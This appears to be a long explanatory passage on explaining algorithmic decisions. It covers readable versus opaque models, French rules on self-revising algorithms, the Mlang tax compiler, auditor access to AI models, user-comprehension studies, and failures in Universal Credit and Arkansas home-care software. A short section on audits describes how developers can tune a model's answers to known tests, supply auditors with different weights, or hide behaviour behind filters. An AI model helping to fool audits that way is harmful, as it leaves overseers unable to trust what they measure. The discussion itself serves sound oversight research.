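In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted a readable model that added up separate scores for the inputs. It won a prize, and Rudin reports that readable models did as well as opaque ones on FICO's data. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a broader comparison on nearly 100 datasets. For almost 70% of them, a readable model was available with no loss of accuracy. For the other 30% or so, readable models were less accurate.

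*EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) produced rule sets by repeatedly combining and altering the most successful ones. Its rules for preventing heart failure and treating diabetes performed about as well as neural networks trained on the same data.

The standard of comparison has since risen. A *tabular foundation model* is a large network trained once on a huge number of tables, often artificial. A bank can then give it past loans along with a new application and get a prediction without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters, which the company introduced in September. That model and a slower variant hold the top two places on *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053.

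TabArena rates models on the Elo scale, where the gap between two models' ratings gives the share of comparisons the higher-rated one should win. TabPFN-3.5 has 1,866 points and the best version of *boosted trees*, which add up the results of many small decision trees, has 1,404, so TabPFN-3.5 should win about 93% of the time. Boosted trees were the usual choice for data in tables for many years, and Rudin used them as her example of the best available accuracy. A readable model that ties with boosted trees may therefore no longer tie with the best opaque model.

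In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That now looks too strong, though Elo scores are based on how often a model wins, not by how much. Prior Labs gives an example of how relative scores can mislead. On two TabArena datasets, one of them about bankruptcies among Polish companies, TabPFN-3.5 and a rival model were both nearly perfect, so the absolute differences were tiny even though the rival seemed well ahead. The company's results tables include no readable models, so they don't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by using one.

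*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) includes logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs that people can usually read. The paper scores each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. On a breast cancer dataset, logistic regression scored 0.852, above an ordinary neural network (0.816) but below a version of TabPFN (0.886). On another dataset, logistic regression scored a perfect 1.000 and the same version of TabPFN scored 0.976. The breast cancer result fits Babic and Cohen's warning about accuracy in medicine.

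Banks also face a harder task than TabArena's, because they train models on old loans and apply them to later applicants, whereas TabArena splits its data at random. Prior Labs found that on data split by time, carefully tuned ordinary networks were still ahead overall, and TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals only on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

Foundation models may also become partly readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of such models so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. Across 55 datasets, the altered models did as well as existing ones. A bank could use this to tell the applicant that her score came mostly from 20 past borrowers, 14 of whom defaulted. But the layers that determine which borrowers count as similar to her are as opaque as before.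 *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside TabPFN, but researchers still understand little about how such models reach their predictions.

### Images, speech and free text

Nobody has written or learned a short list of readable rules that comes close to neural networks at recognizing objects or speech, or at understanding free text. In a photograph, for example, the inputs are pixels, and a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is darker than 0.3, answer cat" is useless to a reader and would fail as soon as the cat moved. Shahrzad and colleagues, who advocate rules, still prefer deep learning for large collections of images, speech or text.

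Rudin's theory helps explain the difference. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't vary by chance, so little noise keeps good models from outperforming mediocre ones. A complicated network can be almost perfect, and simple models are less accurate.

Her group has made image networks somewhat more readable by having them compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. The network actually uses these comparisons to classify the picture, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. But training also determined what counts as a resemblance, so a reader can see which parts matched but not why they matched.

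A bank that wanted to consider applicants' letters could have a language model extract facts from them and then apply ordinary rules to those facts, as in the Dutch insolvency example. The extraction would still be opaque, but applicants could check the extracted facts against their letters.

### What a readable model costs

Rudin's claim about accuracy assumes that the inputs are already meaningful, which takes work. She learned this on a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the data included free-text repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the models, noticing errors and rebuilding the inputs. She plausibly takes this as evidence that readability can improve accuracy, but it also shows that a short model may require a lot of work.

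Readable models can also take more computation to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models sparse took significantly longer to train. The extra time hardly matters for a bank that trains a model once a year.

Readable rules can also have an unreadable input, such as a "stability" score that a neural network calculates from bank statements. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her stability was below 0.4, she learns almost nothing about why she was refused.

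Small gaps in accuracy may matter in practice. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable and opaque models on two public tasks: finding students at risk of failing, and finding houses worth at least $645,000 for tax assessors to inspect. In both tasks, the best opaque model was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best readable one. But assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85% were worth at least $645,000 for the best opaque model and 78% for the best readable one, a difference of about 17 houses in 250 inspections.

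Only one of the three opaque models had this advantage, and there was no such gap for the students. A bank therefore has to measure accuracy on the decisions it will make, because an overall percentage can hide a difference between models on those decisions.

Data-entry mistakes can also erase the advantage an opaque model showed in tests. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers. One wrong answer in 130 may not change the result, but it is harder to find than one on a three-answer form.

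### Whether people understand readable models better

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people found the readable models easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 who worked in property for the housing task. Each participant used one opaque model and one readable model. For each, they had to predict the model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that most influenced its output overall.

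On average, participants did no better with readable models than with opaque ones on either task, and they found the readable ones more confusing. Many assumed that the question at the top of a decision tree was the most important, even when it wasn't. The opaque models came with less information, sometimes only a general description and a ranking of the inputs, and having less to read seems to have helped.

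The result is a good reason not to assume that a bank has explained its decisions once it publishes a decision tree. But people can guess that a student with many past failures will count as "at risk" without knowing anything about the model. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and some misunderstood the question about the most important input. An auditor with a day to work can follow the tree and establish exactly what it does in every case, which she can't do with a thousand trees that vote, even if their usual answer is easy to guess.

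### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

France legally limits which systems a public authority may choose. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that a self-learning algorithm might change its own rules, so the authority wouldn't know which rules it had applied and would in effect have handed its rule-making power to the algorithm.

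The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law because it came with safeguards. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and describe its main features on request. If it can't describe them without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone. If the person appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm, and a court can later require it to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The authority also may not decide solely by an algorithm that uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

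The Conseil constitutionnel then added that the authority must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. It therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation can't be the sole basis of a decision. A Conseil dossier for a 2023 case lists the decision among its precedents on algorithms.

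The conclusion is narrower than the reason for it. Suppose a public lending agency could choose among four systems:

| System | Can people read it? | Does the ban on self-revision allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule list that never changes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule list that software refits every night without approval | Yes | No |
| Large neural network, fixed after training | No | Yes |
| Large neural network that officials approve after each retraining | No | Yes |

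As worded, the ban depends on who authorizes the rules, not on whether anyone can explain them. It would apply if the nightly software moved the debt limit from 0.35 to 0.34 and kept a log, even though the agency could then explain every refusal fully. An official could comply with the ban by approving new network weights after looking only at their test results.

The general duty to explain does concern explainability, and it may well exclude both networks. That depends on what "in detail" requires, which the decision doesn't settle. A network could pass if a counterfactual were enough, but no large network could pass today if the agency had to describe the steps that led to the refusal in terms the applicant could understand. The decision also describes the law as covering rules and criteria that the authority defined in advance, and lawyers could argue about whether an agency that trains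 a network has "defined" its weights.

Authorship still matters because public authorities need a legal basis for their rules, and citizens can hold an official responsible only for rules that an official adopted. The nightly rule list would fail this requirement even if every version were clear. But authorship shouldn't stand in for explainability, because an official can take responsibility for a network without being able to tell an applicant why she was refused.

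### An opacity that somebody chose

Suppose the bank uses a large network to refuse the applicant, although an equally accurate rule list was available. By the removal test, the barrier to explaining the network's steps is inherent, but the barrier to giving her a decision she could follow is institutional, because the bank could have used the list. The inherent barrier to explaining the network therefore doesn't excuse the bank for giving her a decision she can't follow.

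For a system that recognizes faces, both barriers are inherent at present, because no readable model performs well enough. The choice is hardest when a readable model exists but is slightly less accurate. If it makes one more mistake per hundred applicants, a bank with 10,000 applicants a year would make 100 more wrong decisions, and some of these would deny loans to people who would have repaid them. Giving everyone else a readable decision may or may not justify those extra mistakes. The bank is free to choose either model, so it owes applicants a justification for its choice.

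Rudin has proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems the better first step, because without those figures nobody can tell whether the opacity was avoidable. In lending, usually only the bank has the data to produce them, and a bank that never tried to build a readable model has no grounds for saying it needed an opaque one.

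## How access to internals limits explanation

A bank decides who may see its model and loan records, so it is usually the only party that can show it needed an opaque model. That control also limits explanations, because applicants, auditors and researchers can work out only as much about a refusal as their access to the system allows.

### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an applicant has the decision and perhaps a copy of the facts in her file. She can correct a wrong fact, but she has to take any explanation on trust.

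With *query access*, she can submit invented applications and see whether the bank would accept them. Assuming that lower payments never count against her, she can find the highest payment the bank would accept by repeatedly halving the range between 0 and 900. After about ten queries, she knows that the limit is 840 a month if the bank uses the rule list, or 810 if it uses the network. Changing one fact at a time shows her that the refusal depended on all three. But she can't prove that the bank refuses everyone with no guarantor, a ratio above 0.35 and less than 5 years in the job, because there are too many combinations to try. If the bank also refused people who fill in the form in capital letters, she would probably never think to test that.

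The next level adds *scores*. The rule list has none, but the network's score is 0.3 at payments of 900 and 0.2 at 870. She can guess that 810 would bring it down to 0, and one more query confirms this. She can also calculate how much each input contributed.

With *source code or weights*, she can get the trace and work out exact ranges, by reading the rule list or doing some algebra on the small network. The last level is *training data, design documents and logs*. The documents may contain the reason for the 0.35 in R2, and the logs show which version of the system handled her case.

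| Access | Loan rule list | Loan network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision | Nothing she can check | Nothing she can check |
| Queries | Counterfactuals; a sufficient reason made of her exact facts; an attribution of the yes-or-no result | The same |
| Scores | Nothing more | An attribution of the score |
| Code or weights | A readable trace; sufficient reasons with exact ranges | A trace through unnamed quantities; sufficient reasons with exact ranges |
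| Data, documents, logs | A justification, if somebody recorded it | A justification from test results and training data |

If a model has millions of parameters, computing the exact ranges in the fourth row might take too long. The levels also don't have to come in this order. For example, the bank could send the applicant the memo behind R2 and still keep its code secret.

### The French income tax program

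Three outside researchers went through most of these levels of access with the program that calculates French income tax. Their paper, *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020), describes a rule-based system in two parts. The first is about 90,000 lines of rules in M, a language the tax authority designed around 1990. The authority published most of these rules after numerous information requests. The second is 35,000 lines of C that run the M rules several times with different settings. The authority withheld this code because it feared that someone could exploit flaws in it with malicious inputs.

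Without the second part, nobody could reproduce the tax. Suppose the bank published R1 to R3 but withheld a program that runs the list twice, ignoring student loans the second time, and accepts anyone who passes either run. If 100 of the applicant's 900 a month goes towards a student loan, the second run counts only 800, which gives a ratio of 0.333, and she is accepted. Even someone who had read every published rule would have predicted a refusal. The French program does something similar when it switches off a category of tax credits for one run.

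The published rules were also hard to interpret, because M treats blank boxes on the tax form in an unusual way. A simplified rule in the paper gives a larger tax break to households with more than two children and a minimum break to everyone else. If a household leaves the box for children blank, comparing that blank with 2 gives another blank, so the household would get a blank instead of the minimum break. To prevent this, the rule uses "number of children + 0", which turns a blank into a zero. A reader who didn't know this would think the "+ 0" was a mistake.

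The researchers began by querying the authority's simplified online simulator, which takes a little over 200 inputs, while the full program takes 2,459. After the authority published the rules, the researchers entered made-up test cases into the simulator by hand and corrected their account of M whenever its results differed from theirs. This work persuaded the authority to take them seriously, and it let them read the remaining code in its offices on condition that they took no information away.

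The visit settled questions that the queries had not. For example, M rounds 0.49996 up to 1, where ordinary rounding gives 0. If fractions are evenly spread, the two methods differ on only about one positive number in 20,000, so a tester could easily miss the difference. Working out what M programs mean took over a year in all.

Merigoux and colleagues then wrote Mlang, a new compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), and replaced the withheld C with a short program in a new language, M++. Together, these computed the expected tax in all 476 usable cases from a private test collection that the authority's lawyers write by hand. Being able to run this version freely also let the researchers generate new cases automatically, which covered parts of the calculation that the lawyers' tests did not. They still lacked the tests for tax that the authority adjusts after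 an audit.

The barrier to tracing a French tax bill was institutional by the removal test, though specialists took a long time to remove it. The project helped less with justifying the bill. MLanguage's public description of the project, *The Mlang compiler*, warns that passing the tests shows only that Mlang reproduces the authority's calculation, and that the calculation itself may depart from the law. Grimmelmann (2022) is more enthusiastic in *Programming Languages and Law*. He thinks M++ lets people understand and debate French tax law in new ways because it tries to follow the tax code clause by clause. That describes Catala better than M++, which mainly controls how often the M rules run and with which inputs. The designers of M++ leave a language for translating the tax code itself to a later project.

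Independent versions of a rule system can still expose errors. The 2026 paper *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* mentions that a Catala version of the French family benefit rules matched the official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another public model of French taxes and benefits.

### What France has published since

In 2020 the researchers expected the French tax authority to process all tax returns with Mlang within a few years. By 2022 the software company OCamlPro was preparing Mlang to calculate tax for more than 30 million families (OCamlPro, 2022). That year the company compared Mlang with the existing calculator on real taxpayers' data and reported that the two behaved alike and ran at about the same speed. It planned a production version for the end of 2023.

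By September 2022, according to MLanguage, Mlang passed all the authority's private tests for the tax on incomes from 2018 to 2021. The project has published its own reconstruction of the withheld code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation for several years, but the authority has published neither the original nor its tests. The project closed its public repository to changes on 30 January 2026. code.gouv.fr's *Mlang*, an entry in a government catalogue of public code, shows that the tax authority opened a copy on its own pages at about that time. The authority has evidently taken charge of the compiler, but hosting it doesn't prove that the authority now uses it to calculate real tax bills.

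Publication of the rules has been less steady. According to code.gouv.fr's *ir-calcul*, the entry for the M rules, nobody had added code for more than a year by December 2025, so the rules for that year's tax returns were apparently missing. For taxpayers who don't read code, the authority's website, impots.gouv.fr (2022), outlines the calculation in fifteen steps.

Few people who ask a French organization about its algorithms obtain as much as the Mlang researchers did. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers used their legal rights to ask public and private bodies about fourteen algorithms, ranging from a model that estimates the risk of tax fraud to the algorithm in a metro turnstile. They received six replies on the substance. Only Pôle emploi, the employment agency, disclosed anything: the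 source code it used to prioritize jobseekers' emails. The turnstile request failed too, although a turnstile is not hard to understand.

Some people don't know to ask for an explanation because they don't know that an algorithm was used. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that tax notices still seemed to lack the legally required statement about the use of an algorithm. In five of the 163 court rulings that Ducros and colleagues studied, judges faulted claimants for not proving that an algorithm was involved, even though the claimants were complaining that nobody had told them.

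### When everyone has the weights

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight network and, on the first day, rerun a decision from the same inputs and settings without understanding anything about how the network works. The Mlang researchers took more than a year to reproduce the French tax calculation. They had to learn what a blank meant before their version gave the right tax, so by the time they could reproduce the calculation they could also explain it.

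Open-weight models like Qwen3-32B are hard to explain even though their weights are public, so secrecy is not the main barrier to explaining networks. Developers with complete access to their own closed models have much the same difficulty, as Anthropic's circuit tracing showed.

Open weights remove some institutional barriers. A bank that runs an open-weight network on its own computers can keep the exact version that refused an applicant, and let her or an auditor query it as often as they like. But the network's developers often keep the training data private.

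### Whether auditors need more than queries

Outside auditors of the leading closed models have mostly relied on querying them. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than this. They call query access *black-box* and full access to the weights and activations *white-box*. *Outside-the-box* access covers information beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

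An auditor who can only query a model may find a fault, but a finite number of queries can't show that there isn't one unless she makes further assumptions. Her choice of queries also influences what she finds, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. She can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it.

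A chatbot might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the chatbot must collect conversations and look for signs of this. With white-box access, she can train a simple classifier to tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can, the chatbot is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to those views. This is better evidence than many harmless conversations, but the failure of one classifier doesn't prove that a better one would fail. If the classifier succeeds, the chatbot may still not use the information.

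Auditors also need access to training data and documentation. Casper and colleagues point to researchers who were able to find hateful and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets only because they had the data. Documentation can show why a developer chose one design over another.

The case for white-box access is weaker when the aim is to explain a single decision. Casper and colleagues say this access allows better explanations based on gradients, the exact slopes of the score, but LIME found those slopes for the loan network from queries. Integrated Gradients requires the internals, but it was among the methods that performed little better than guessing in the attribution tests described earlier. White-box access helps more when researchers use it to test an intermediate step, as they did when they suppressed the preeclampsia features.

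*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, another 2024 paper, argues that any informative audit requires at least query access. Queries show how the system will behave, work on any type of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so the two positions are compatible. A developer granting white-box access might hand over weights other than the ones it uses. Auditors can check for this by querying both the supplied model and the deployed system and comparing their answers.

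### Security and cost

Developers object that auditors might leak their models. A leak could expose a company's trade secrets and help people who want to misuse the model. In 2021, while lobbying the EU on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

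They propose three kinds of protection. Auditors could work through an interface that runs their analyses on the developer's computers without letting them copy the weights. They could work on site in a secure room, as the Mlang researchers in effect did and as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those financial auditors already accept, could cover what the auditors remember afterwards.

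The interface is the hardest of these to design, because harmless-looking numbers can reveal the weights. In the loan network, the applicant's ratio of 0.375 contributes 3 to h1. An auditor who sees both numbers can divide 3 by 0.375 to recover the weight, 8. Casper and colleagues accept that such interfaces need more research, and they want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer thinks a request would reveal too much.

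On-site work is expensive, although other industries pay for it. Access to documents and code can also save money. Retraining a model to test it requires settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding, and an auditor without them has to find them from scratch. Cost is hardly an objection for a system like the loan rule list, which an auditor could read in a minute.

Outside audits of leading models were voluntary when Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024. A US executive order required some developers to share test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and can request technical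 access, including to source code. It has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2026.

The Commission's access could go far beyond querying a model, but it doesn't directly help the refused applicant. The Commission uses it to check compliance and investigate large-scale risks. It also covers only general-purpose models, which excludes a network that a bank trained only to score loans.

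### When the organization itself has no access

So far the bank has had full access to its own system, but many organizations buy or rent theirs. Suppose the bank sends each application to a supplier's network and gets back a score. Its loan officers then have the third level of access at best. The supplier's contract may limit them further by setting a fee for every query, which discourages the bank from searching for counterfactuals, or by forbidding attempts to work out how the model operates. If the supplier retrained the network in May and kept no copy of the old one, the bank can't rerun an application it refused in March.

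A bank can know just as little about a rule-based system if it buys one from a supplier that keeps the rule list secret. The bank can tell the applicant that she was refused, and perhaps that 840 a month would have been low enough, but it can't show her rule R2.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores banks use to decide on loans. As Ducros and colleagues explain, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision under EU data protection law, even though the bank's decision came later. One of the court's reasons was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally doesn't have the necessary information.

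French public bodies can't easily leave explanation to a supplier, because they have to control an algorithm well enough to explain its decisions in detail. An agency that receives only scores could hardly meet that duty, whatever its contract says. Before signing a contract, the agency would have to negotiate for a version number with every score, copies of old versions, and the right to have someone inspect the code.

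## How technical competence limits explanation

An agency gains little from the right to inspect a supplier's code if nobody there can read code. The people who give, receive or produce explanations may also lack the skills they need. An applicant may receive a correct explanation that she can't follow. A loan officer may have every rule on his screen and still be unable to say why the bank refused her. A data scientist may run an explanation tool properly but misread the result.

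All of these barriers are institutional under the removal test, because a more skilled person could overcome them. But a bank can train its staff and not its applicants, so its letters can explain only as much as an untrained reader can follow.

### What an untrained reader can follow

Early experiments compared formats. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had people solve problems using decision tables, decision trees, if-then rules, or rules that test a weighted sum of several inputs. Tables did significantly better on accuracy, speed and confidence, and users preferred them. As a decision table, the bank's rule list looks like this:

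| Guarantor? | Ratio above 0.35? | Under 5 years in the job? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Any | Any | Accept |
| No | No | Any | Accept |
| No | Yes | No | Accept |
| No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

An applicant can find her row and ignore the rest, whereas R3 ("otherwise, accept") means nothing without the rules above it.

Lage, Chen and colleagues later studied what makes a set of rules slow to use, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They asked people to choose meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed results from 367. They excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions, though many of those who failed were just rushing to get paid. Each extra line in the rules added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, and each newly defined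 concept added about six seconds.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a concept's conditions than when it used a name defined elsewhere. Suppose the bank defined a "settled" applicant as one with a guarantor or at least 5 years in the job, and refused anyone with a ratio above 0.35 who wasn't settled. A programmer would find that tidy, but applicants would probably read it more slowly than a rule that lists all three facts.

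Longer and more complex rules had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether changing one fact would alter the result than to predict the result, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant cares most about whether a change would alter her result, so the bank should work this out for her even if it also sends her the rules.

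Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found the same difficulty in a larger experiment, with 340 people and 27,600 trials. They used a decision tree, a list of weights, or both to explain small neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms. The weights helped more with the wines, where the effects of the inputs roughly add up, and the tree helped more with the mushrooms, where they don't. People could use the tree while looking at it but found it harder than the weights to use from memory. Earlier studies disagreed about which format is better, perhaps partly because they used different datasets.

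Asking people which explanation they like doesn't establish whether they understand the system. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants rated rule-based explanations the easiest and most satisfying, but no style significantly changed their confidence in their decisions. Even testing whether people can predict a system's decisions can miss a misunderstanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that some people predicted the decisions accurately but described the system's rule wrongly.

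Shortening an explanation can also make it less accurate. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) starts with a formula that predicts loan default by multiplying 42 facts together. Every part of the formula is visible, but few people would want to read it. The paper reduces it to a rule with seven facts, which predicts default when, for example, the time since the last payment is "high". Finance professionals and AI researchers found simplified versions like this more readable, though the two groups preferred different ones.

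Some of the simplified rules still predicted default well but ranked borrowers differently from the original formula. If a bank used the original formula to make decisions and a simplified rule to explain them, the reasons it gave applicants would sometimes not match its decisions. The bank could avoid this by using the simplified rule for both, but applicants would still need to know what value the rule counts as "high".

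### Seeing a model and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, on whether people who can follow a model notice when it goes wrong. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but the two versions nearly always made the same predictions.

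People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model predicted far too high a price because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

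A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth, they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among those warned, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

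The participants were laypeople using one simple kind of model, so loan officers might do better. But the remedies are easy enough to try anyway. The bank could have officers read the file and form a view before they see the system's decision, and its software could flag unusual applicants, such as a judge appointed for life three years ago.

### What readers add to an explanation

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that assessed requests for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally understood the information in each explanation, but when asked about something it didn't cover, they often made up a plausible answer without realizing it. For example, one chart showed how the score would change if a single input varied, and participants treated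 features of the curve as evidence of how important that input was.

More explanations didn't reliably help, whether they came from a dashboard or a chatbot that picked the right method for each question. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells the user what the current explanation can't show, and why, before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognize unsupported conclusions. A bank could do something similar in a letter by stating below the list of main reasons that the list doesn't show how much would have to change for a different decision.

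Professional training doesn't prevent such mistakes. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Xuan and colleagues summarize the finding as widespread misuse. If a data scientist takes an attribution of 0 to mean that the applicant's years in her job didn't matter, the loan officer may repeat this mistake to her.

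People who know the subject can still struggle to understand an explanation. *XALIGN* (2026) describes a meteorology data expert who had more trouble connecting attributions with the rules extracted from a model than participants trained in explanation methods did. The experts in that study suggested adding a plain-language summary.

### Universal Credit

Universal Credit is a British benefit for people on low incomes, in or out of work. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it each month from fixed rules, partly by software. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023) examines how well the department explains the results. It was written for the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), which reviewed about 2,500 cases and interviewed 13 advisers and 28 claimants. Advisers report cases to CPAG because something has gone wrong, so the research shows how explanations fail but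 can't be used to estimate how often they do.

The monthly payment statement contains a fairly good trace. In a mock-up by the charity, a couple with two children qualify for four amounts:

- 525.72 as the standard amount for a couple
- 925.01 for housing
- 489.16 for the children
- 1,000.00 for childcare

These add up to £2,939.89. The couple take home £4,772.25 from their jobs. The first £344 doesn't count, and every pound above that reduces the benefit by 55 pence, so the department deducts 0.55 × 4,428.25 = £2,435.54 and pays £504.35. The statement also shows that their rent of £1,300 brings them only £925.01 because that is the local limit. Mears and Howes credit the department with improving these statements considerably.

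But the statement leaves out any amounts the family did not get. One mother didn't know that her son's disability benefit could entitle her to an extra amount of Universal Credit, and she had gone without it for over a year and a half. MYCIN could show a doctor which rules had failed and on which condition, and the department could do something similar. Mears and Howes suggest a full version of the statement that lists every possible amount and greys out the ones that don't apply.

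Some of the figures are also hard to check. One claimant paid for childcare by the calendar month, but her benefit periods ran from the 24th of each month to the 23rd of the next. The department covered 85% of her costs. Because its figure combined parts of two invoices, she gave up trying to work out whether it was right.

#### Overwritten records

When the department changed a past decision, its software replaced the old statement with the new one. A claimant called Timothy had saved a statement showing £780 for housing, but the online version later showed £860. The only sign of the change was a date hidden under a link about appeals. In another case, officials insisted that a carer had received an extra payment because their screen showed it, even though the carer was providing bank statements to prove otherwise.

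People who made a new claim also lost access to their old online journal, which held their messages and decision letters. They could get these back by asking the helpline, making a formal request for their data or waiting for the papers in an appeal. But their old job applications stayed visible, so the software was able to keep records from one claim to the next.

#### Reasons too thin to appeal against

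A claimant normally has to ask the department to reconsider a decision before she can appeal to a tribunal. To make that request effectively, she has to know what to dispute. One mock-up letter demands £1,457.06 because of changes to "Housing; Children; Take-home pay; Other benefits; and Advances", but doesn't show how much each change contributed. The department had a monthly breakdown on an internal screen, which officials could have sent without any technical skill.

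Letters about the right to live in Britain were worse. They listed the rights of residence that might qualify someone and said that officials had considered only the relevant ones, without saying which. A French woman lost her benefit after she fell ill during pregnancy and stopped working. She couldn't have learned from the standard letter that the department had looked only at her immigration status, not at whether she still counted as a worker.

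The notices also misstated or left out deadlines. One gave 19 August 2022 as the last day for a request, but the law allowed requests until 20 August. None mentioned that the department could accept a late request up to 13 months after the decision, so some people may have given up while they still had time.

#### Officials who can't explain

Some officials couldn't explain decisions even when people asked. One adviser asked why a client owed money for housing and learned only that the client had been "overpaid housing costs". Another client's arrears were £401 short. After the adviser sent in her own calculation and chased a reply, an official explained that the system had not recognized an earlier correction to the client's housing costs.

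The software may cause some of these failures. Mears, in an article also called *You reap what you code*, gives the example of a claimant who starts receiving a disability or carer's benefit. By law, the resulting increase in Universal Credit is backdated to the start of that benefit, whenever she reports it. But officials handle such cases with a form called "late reporting of a change", which asks why she was late. An official who relies on the form may wrongly refuse the back payment and give her lateness as the reason. The charity couldn't check similar forms because the department said the system was too "dynamic" and "branching" for it to provide screenshots.

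#### The department's reply

In September 2022 the department said that its designers knew claimants couldn't see earlier statements, but that showing both versions would take complex technical work. In May 2023 it said it closed old journals because a new partner might see information about a previous one. That is a good reason to hide some messages from the new partner, but not to hide a claimant's own decision letters from her.

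After the report came out, the department said it would meet the charity to discuss the findings, according to Computer Weekly's *Charity demands transparency in digital universal credit system*. Sophie Howes told the magazine that the design team knew about the problems but had many competing priorities. A British parliamentary group discussed the report in March 2024 (Bingham Centre, 2024). It is unclear whether the department has since stopped overwriting statements.

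CPAG's *You reap what you code Rule of Law scorecard* (2023) also recommends publishing the system's source code. Publishing it would help specialists determine whether a repeated mistake comes from the program or from the officials using it, but most claimants would benefit more from a better letter explaining the decision.

### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, Arkansas state nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state then replaced that judgment with fixed rules. A nurse still interviewed each person, but software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a group with a set number of hours.

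Colin Lecher reported on the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of care a week, and the software cut this to 32 although her condition hadn't improved. When people asked why, nurses could say only that the computer had decided.
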